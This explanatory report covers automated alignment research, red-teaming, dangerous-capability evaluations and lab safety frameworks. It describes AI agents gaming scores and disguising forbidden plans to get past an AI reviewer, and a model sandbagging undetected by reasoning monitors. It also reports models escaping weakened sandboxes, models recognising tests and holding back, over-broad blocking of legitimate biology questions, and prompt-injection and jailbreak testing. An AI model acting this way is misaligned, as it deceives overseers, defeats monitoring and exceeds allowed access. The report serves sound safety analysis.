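Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000 in total. The comparison was uneven because the agents could invent methods and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed their answer to one question at a time and watched the score to work out which answer was right. The best method still worked when the researchers applied it to mathematics and programming problems, but another promising one failed on programming.

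Anthropic researchers have also used AI agents to reduce misbehaviour in models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extends the idea to ten failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy and reward hacking.

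The researchers assigned five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small open-weight model, received a score, and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

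Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on one test and 0.4 on another gets a combined score of 0.6, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4. If it makes no progress on the second test, its combined score is zero.

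The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The best method for each failure closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, Diario TI reported in *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026). Each of these methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted.

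This is good evidence that the agents hadn't merely learned to satisfy particular tests, but it doesn't establish that they can fix misbehaviour in general. The researchers first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which describes the findings better.

The researchers also asked for ideas from 28 people who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human approach closed 20 percent, according to Clubic's *Anthropic montre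 comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts and only the best one counted. Picking the highest of so many slightly random scores also favours lucky results. On three of the seven failures, the agents had a low score to beat, because no human idea scored above zero while leaving the model's general abilities intact. Researchers at a frontier lab, with more time and better resources, might have done better.

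A fairer test would give people as many hours as the agents to run experiments and revise their ideas, though people would probably still try far fewer methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it trained models on, while the human participants received $150 an hour.

The evidence that agents benefit from human guidance is less clear. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. But Wen and colleagues got faster progress and a higher final score when they gave each agent a different broad direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on a few familiar approaches. The two studies used different problems and different versions of Claude, and either could explain why their results differ.

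Even the agents that chose their own direction relied heavily on published research. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on an approach human researchers published in 2023. In a trial that also targeted sycophancy, removing the agents' survey of earlier research lowered the share of the gap they closed from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

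Someone also has to monitor the agents for cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of the methods in the final results came from these 39 attempts. The researchers point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so this is weak evidence about agents that try harder.

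### Research without a score to chase

Many research questions have no score that an agent can use to measure its progress. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables has changed in character.

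The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used. They had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and a separate allowance for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The organisers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

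The agents' judgement was much worse. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. AI reviewers often raised the same objections as the human experts, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

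Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults. The evidence is still thin because it covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the organisers acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But bias can't easily explain why the papers broke the conference's length limit, left out basic justification for their data and drew conclusions that didn't follow.

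The most obvious difference from the study by Chen and colleagues is that the agents here had to decide for themselves what would answer the question and whether they had it, whereas in that study people had already decided what a good result was and built tests for it. The standards also differed, because beating an untested idea is easier than writing a paper for a top conference. Together, the two studies suggest that agents are already useful when people can measure success, but unreliable when the agents have to choose the measure themselves.

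### Whether it helps to be inside

None of these studies gave similar researchers different levels of access and compared what they achieved. The evidence that working inside a lab improves research comes from particular projects that outsiders couldn't have done.

In one experiment, Wen and colleagues checked the agents' work by trying one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The method had produced impressive results on small models, but in this first trial on a commercial model it improved the result by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they hadn't adapted the method well enough. Nobody would have known about the failure without access to Anthropic's training systems.

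Another involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Chen and colleagues gave it to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, and allowed the agent to create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, the agent produced roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65 percent of the gap on an audit of all ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72 percent.

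Anthropic's full training has to address many problems besides those ten. The agent also spent its 60 hours improving its score on the same kind of audit used for the final result, so the small difference makes the agent look better than it is. Even so, the experiment bears on whether a model can help align its successor, which matters a great deal to labs. Outsiders can't study that without an unfinished frontier model.

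Outsiders may also have to work with weaker tools. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't include Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, in their trial because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

The advantage is smaller for developing methods. The sandbagging contest and *AuditBench* both used Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers published their models so that others could repeat the work. Many of the people involved weren't permanent lab staff, including government researchers, academics and participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

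Outsiders also notice things that a lab's own researchers miss. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic (2025) said it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. OpenAI's testers were unusually well equipped for outsiders.

### What one more researcher could add

These experiments suggest that a new safety researcher will add less by trying variations on known methods, because agents can try many of them cheaply. Wen and colleagues think the main constraint on alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

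Agents can also help build tests, as Anthropic's auditing work showed. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends using agents to study and improve how people check AI systems' work. People would still have to decide which dangers to test for, whether a good score is valid, and when the evidence is strong enough to act on. A researcher who is good at these judgments could become more valuable as agents improve, since one well-designed test can guide thousands of experiments.

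Mistakes in those decisions are also the hardest to notice. Researchers at the AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that many alignment research tasks have no clear standard of success and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. AI agents doing this research could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a model is safe, even if they weren't trying to sabotage anything.

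Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers accept, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Agents may also make mistakes unlike any a person would make, or use arguments that people can't follow. Copies of a model are likely to share blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the agents that treated weak negative results as real findings made a similar error.

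The experiments' value also depends on which failures they cover. Chen and colleagues chose the failures they studied partly because public tests for them already existed. A catastrophe could come from a failure that nobody has named, or from one so rare that ordinary testing never produces it. It could also come from one that develops only over days of independent work, where each experiment would be slow and expensive. Problems may also appear in groups of agents. Anthropic researchers found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

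Nobody has shown how much an improvement on these tests lowers the chance of catastrophe. Closing 85 percent of a gap on deception tests in a model with about two billion weights doesn't mean that a frontier model is 85 percent less likely to deceive. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes such audits as only proxies for real-world misalignment. The researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

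## Red-teaming: what tests of models before release show

Safety training tries to change how a model tends to behave, while dangerous-capability evaluations measure what it could do for someone who wants to cause a catastrophe, regardless of those tendencies. The evaluations' results are easier to link to action than those of most alignment research, because the labs' safety frameworks depend on them.

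### From a threat to a verdict

Evaluators first choose which harm to test for. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Threat modellers then decide which kind of attacker to study. Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help making new ones. A test for one may reveal little about the other, since a beginner needs help with laboratory basics and an expert needs good ideas.

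Testers can't ask people to build a weapon, so scientists who know the field break the threat into smaller tasks and look for harmless versions of them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers about ten such tests, including knowledge questions, virology problems, computational biology, experts questioning the model, and trials of how much the model helped people plan.

Engineers on the lab's red team then try to get the best performance they can out of the model, a process called elicitation. The result alone doesn't show how much the model helps, because a determined person can already learn a lot from search engines and textbooks. Researchers therefore compare how well people do with the model and without it, and call the difference uplift. This comparison is the slowest and most expensive step, so labs often rely on estimates instead.

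Other testers attack the safeguards that the lab will use with the model after release. These testers include the lab's own red-teamers, contractors, and members of the public who earn rewards for reporting failures. Finally, the staff who apply the safety framework judge all the evidence against the capability threshold.

Outside organisations repeat parts of this work. Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

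### Getting a model to do its best

A poor score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to elicit it, so weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. If a model completes a dangerous task in 10 percent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. Someone who makes ten independent attempts, and can recognise a success, has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Criminals may also have months to find better instructions or connect the model to better tools, while the tester had days.

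Refusals cause a similar problem. A model that refuses a task scores badly even if it can do it, and a thief who copies the weights can train the refusals away. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version, which has had less safety training. Anthropic used one to measure how well Claude Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

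Testers sometimes admit that their elicitation wasn't good enough. One of Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 4.6 examined whether the model could time harmful actions for the greatest effect. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the elicitation was weak enough to undermine Anthropic's confidence in the result, and the company had no other test. thezvi would plan as if future models have this ability, which is safer when a test can't rule it out.

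For the same model, Anthropic had an AI model check 1,000 randomly sampled records from its dangerous-capability evaluations for refusals and sandbagging. This can catch sandbagging only if the model gives some sign of holding back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI deliberately pushed Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so undetected by systems that read its written reasoning. Astra was mostly following instructions to evade the monitors, so the experiment doesn't show that it does this unprompted. But it does mean that reasoning with no sign of sandbagging is weak evidence of full effort. The brief training that Taylor and colleagues recommended for sandbagging models has the advantage that nobody needs to catch the model holding back.

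### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public measurement of uplift, from an eight-week randomised trial in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

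The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus.

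| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: researchers' assumption before the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core tasks: forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core tasks: actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells: all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells: the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with both the internet and the models. With so few successes, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore stronger evidence against the large effect that the forecasters expected than against a moderate one.

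Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would manage such a task with the internet alone, about 14 would manage it with AI, with a plausible range of 7 to 26. The interval includes no effect and a small reduction in success. They chose this analysis after the main results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

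Other results point to a modest benefit. People with the models grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but the trial showed that those scores greatly overstated how much the models would help a beginner do laboratory work. A beginner may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and written questions don't test manual skill.

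The trial does not show that the danger is small. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with the models never uploaded an image for analysis. The models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figure as an estimate of the worst case, which a safety framework has to consider. On the other hand, the trial left out several obstacles to a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some of the tasks.

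The trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released a month earlier with stronger safeguards because its own tests couldn't rule out that the model would give novices serious help. The trial doesn't show whether that precaution was justified. Its upper limit of 2.6 times is consistent with uplift that a cautious company would want to guard against, and Anthropic had to decide before anyone had run the trial.

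### Biology in the newest system cards

Later evaluations of biological risk have focused on experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce specialists. The company released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

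Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its next top model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as the more restricted Fable 5.2. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 in two exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

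The plans were weak, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how original small variations were and cited research that was only loosely relevant. thezvi agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but complained that outsiders couldn't tell what score would have crossed the threshold.

The experts' statements are also less reliable evidence than a comparison with a control group. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. Experts may judge their own field better than novices do, but they were still guessing how well they would have done without the model.

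### Cyberattack and AI research

Cybersecurity is easier to test, because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. OpenAI rates a model "critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. By the release on 3 September, it had decided that Astra was critical, a rating it had never given a model before.

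ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Without its usual safeguards, Astra scored 100 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for OpenAI's previous flagship model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. Because high scores on known flaws may partly reflect memory, OpenAI also used flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's April knowledge cut-off, and Astra again beat its predecessor. During testing, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. This is stronger evidence of danger than the benchmark scores, because it is the ability that the threshold describes.

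Outside testers don't always agree with the lab or with one another. OpenAI rated a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity and High, the level below, in biology and chemistry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's own biology tests showed slight declines on some measures and small gains on others. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found mixed results, and two leading experts thought the model was poor at coming up with threats. In cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute placed the model among the strongest, while the security firm Irregular found no improvement over the first Astra.

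thezvi's explanation for the biology results is that the model recognised the tests and held back. OpenAI did find more signs of such recognition than in the earlier Astra, so this is possible. But the testers may simply have measured different skills. A lab that had commissioned only one of these assessments would have come away with much more confidence than the evidence justified.

AI research is the third subject of these tests, because faster progress would leave less time for safety work. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. For Mythos 5.2, its best estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic recalculated the figure 100 times and got 2 or more 32 times. It decided that the model was below the threshold. thezvi objected, correctly, that nobody can confidently rule out 2 on those figures. More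 testing would not settle whether a lab should act on its best estimate or on the upper end of the range, because that is a question of policy.

### Attacks on the safeguards

When a model has a dangerous ability, its release depends on whether the safeguards will keep people from using that ability. Anthropic had to judge this for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its red-teamers attacked the safeguards, as did outsiders paid through a bug bounty programme. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

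The US government made Anthropic withdraw the model three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This is consistent with the test result, since a jailbreak can be serious without being universal. thezvi thought everyone had already accepted that skilled people could get past any model's safeguards if they cared enough. But the episode shows how little a company can promise after 1,000 hours of testing, because the public can spend more time than that on a popular model within minutes of its release.

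Even a known failure rate can be misleading, because an attacker can try many times. OpenAI tested Astra against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the attacks, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. But if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once.

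For jailbreaks, OpenAI takes account of this by letting an automated attacker change its approach over several turns and make many attempts. The model passes only if it resists every attempt. OpenAI also used a fixed set of prompts, half of them from an attacking model it had not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attacks. It ran both tests without its classifiers, so they measured only one layer of the defence.

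Red-teaming is most useful for finding failures that a lab can fix. OpenAI retests each model against the jailbreaks that people found in earlier rounds. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller version, it found that they resisted jailbreaks less well than before, so it made them refuse more high-risk requests. thezvi thought that this only partly solved the problem, but it is a clear case of a test leading a company to change its product.

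Fixes can block harmless use. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because skilled attackers can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. This also stopped legitimate scientists from using it. For Opus 5.5, the company temporarily kept a wider safety margin in cybersecurity while it worked to reduce false alarms.

Anthropic has since made its safeguards more selective. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. It has a strong commercial reason to want that to be true, and red-teamers are the people who can check it.

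### When the tests are too easy

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, so the test cannot measure whether a successor is more dangerous, and thezvi considers it essentially saturated for Mythos 5.2 as well. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi makes the same complaint about Anthropic's tests of autonomy and sees no sign that the company was replacing them. OpenAI has dropped two of its prompt injection tests because recent models pass them easily.

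If a model gets full marks on a test of dangerous ability, the lab can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe. It must find a harder test, rely on judgement or assume the model has the ability. When the test is of the model's safeguards, full marks may lead the lab to conclude wrongly that there is nothing left to repair. Designing harder tests is therefore important, but it seems to be falling behind the models. The cause could be a shortage of people or of time, since the next model may arrive before the new test is ready.

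### How long testers get

The biology trial took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost six months after it ended. During the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. More recently, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about seven weeks after Opus 5.5, so an eight-week trial that started on the day Opus 5.5 came out would have ended after a stronger model had replaced it.

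Tests before a release are much shorter. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, used five tasks, and called its evaluation preliminary. It tried to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, or whether AI had already done so. It didn't assess the model's alignment. Ten days may be enough to compare a model with its predecessor on ready-made tasks, but not to recruit volunteers for a laboratory study or to develop and validate a new kind of test.

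Testers inside the labs are also short of time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly rely on automated attackers and graders, which can run thousands of tests in the time a person needs for a few. Automation helps least with tasks that depend on people, such as measuring uplift or deciding whether an expert's plan is feasible.

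Evaluators can gain time by testing an unfinished version of a model. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic eventually released. A reassuring result from a stronger early version is more convincing, because the released model should be less capable. However, an early test may miss abilities that later training adds.

### What a pass leaves open

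If 1,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a million attempts could still include 3,000 successes. The calculation also assumes that real attackers will try the same kinds of attack as the testers, but the most dangerous attackers will be looking for kinds the testers didn't try.

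A pass is harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

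Events outside the planned tests are sometimes more informative. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations where models behaved unexpectedly.

### When a finding changes a decision

The Astra evaluations are the clearest recent example of a finding that changed what a lab did. After the preliminary finding, OpenAI paused those activities involving the model that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then gave only a group of testers initial access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

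The biology result for Opus 5.5 probably changed less. Anthropic already treated comparable models as having CB-1 capabilities and had the safeguards ready, so confirming those capabilities led to a routine decision. Only the CB-2 test could have made a difference. Its value depends on whether some achievable result would have led Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed, so thezvi's question about the missing number matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company revised its threshold for novel weapons in August 2026, so verdicts from before and after that date may not be comparable.

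Evaluators have more influence if they and the decision-makers agree before testing on which results will trigger which safeguards. Without such an agreement, there is never an obvious moment to stop, because each new model is only a little more capable than the last. Even an exact numerical threshold leaves some discretion. Anthropic's rule on AI research applies when the company "observes or expects" enough acceleration. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 after judging it to be below the threshold. The next day, the company disclosed in a filing to investors that it had now met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

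## Evaluation policy: written rules compared with decisions taken

A test result delays a release only if someone with authority acts on it. A lab's safety framework is meant to set out in advance when that person must act. In 2025 and 2026, labs had more to lose by following those rules.

### From a threshold to a recommendation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has staff first choose which dangers to track. A danger qualifies if there is a plausible route to severe harm, if staff can measure the ability that would cause it, and if people couldn't already do the same thing with older tools, such as those of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because persuasion didn't meet the criteria.

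Staff then write the thresholds. A model counts as High in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. The fixed year matters because if staff compared each model only with the previous one, every step could look small while the total danger grew.

OpenAI counts a model as Critical in self-improvement if, among other signs, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, meaning that the acceleration would already have happened by the time anyone could measure it.

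Staff next specify safeguards. To show that criminals couldn't misuse a model, they can argue that its refusals are hard to get past, that monitors would catch offenders before they did too much harm, or that only trustworthy customers have access. Staff need to support each argument with a measurement, such as how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak or how many accounts a red-teamer can open before anyone notices.

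Staff write two reports. The Capabilities Report gives the test results. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.

The hardest judgement is whether the remaining risk is small enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it, and in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what this means in practice. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because staff set a pass mark for each safeguard case by case and the framework contains no failure rate that would rule out a release. Two honest reviewers could read the same report and disagree, so the choice of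 reviewers matters a great deal.

### Who has the final say

At OpenAI, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides and can accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. It can also decide without the group's participation, so the group can't block a launch by withholding its advice.

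The table compares this with the other two labs. The entries on who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from their October 2024 and September 2025 frameworks, respectively, and later versions may differ.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the risk reports | Safety staff, during the launch process |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
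| Who could overrule | The board, advised by its Safety and Security Committee | The board | Not stated in the framework |
| What the lab publishes | Test results and reasons for release, with redactions | System cards and risk reports | Model cards |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of Anthropic's board. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

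A written record can help staff who have to persuade these decision-makers. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. If an executive rejects the group's advice, colleagues can therefore find evidence of it. In practice, the record may be hard to follow. A former employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and politics, that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

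Someone also has to decide which models the rules cover. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Earlier that year, the company had released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a safety report that described it as a frontier model. Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Obsolete pointed out that these decisions didn't break any law at the time because the commitments were voluntary.

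Governments have since begun to turn some of these commitments into legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach. It includes practices that go beyond current law, and OpenAI can revise it whenever it likes.

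### The Head of Preparedness

OpenAI's most senior job in this field has changed hands often. The company formed its Preparedness team in late 2023 to study catastrophic risks from its models. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) dates the team to October, while Obsolete dates it to December, when OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework. The team's first head was Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

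In July 2024, OpenAI moved Madry to AI reasoning work without announcing it publicly. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point he had been the only person in a safety role with any power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, but gave up the job in March 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. SiliconANGLE reports that he later moved to lead recruiting. OpenAI put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and divided the remaining preparedness work among several teams.

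The post then had no permanent holder for about ten months. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised it at $555,000 a year plus shares, according to *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned applicants that the job would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

In February 2026, Altman appointed Dylan Scandinaro, who had spent nine months on Anthropic's technical staff and earlier worked as a product manager at Google DeepMind. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* quotes Altman calling him by far the best candidate he had met. Scandinaro wrote of possible "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was not much time to prevent it.

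His original role lasted about six months. In July, Johannes Heidecke, who ran the wider Safety Systems department, told staff that he was leaving. OpenAI put the safety teams under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of the month.

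OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in separate teams do the work, so the dispute is mostly about whether to call this arrangement a team. Infobae reported in August that Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI but would focus on AI that can improve itself.

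Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July reorganisation by saying that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Specialists who work beside developers may hear about a problem sooner, but they may also find it harder to oppose a launch if their manager is responsible for finishing the model. Constantin adds that no single team now sees all the risks together, which matters when one ability makes another more dangerous. For example, a model that is good at hacking might disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to stop biological misuse.

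The framework kept operating after the team's structure changed. About a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. This suggests the process can continue without a strong head of preparedness, though it doesn't show whether one would have handled Astra better. Anyone considering the job still has reason to expect it to change quickly, since none of its three holders led the team for a full year.

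### Looser rules

The frameworks have also changed. OpenAI used to promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Under the framework it revised in April 2025, OpenAI can release a model with High capability if the safeguards are good enough. The company says it removed the low and medium levels because they had played no part in the process.

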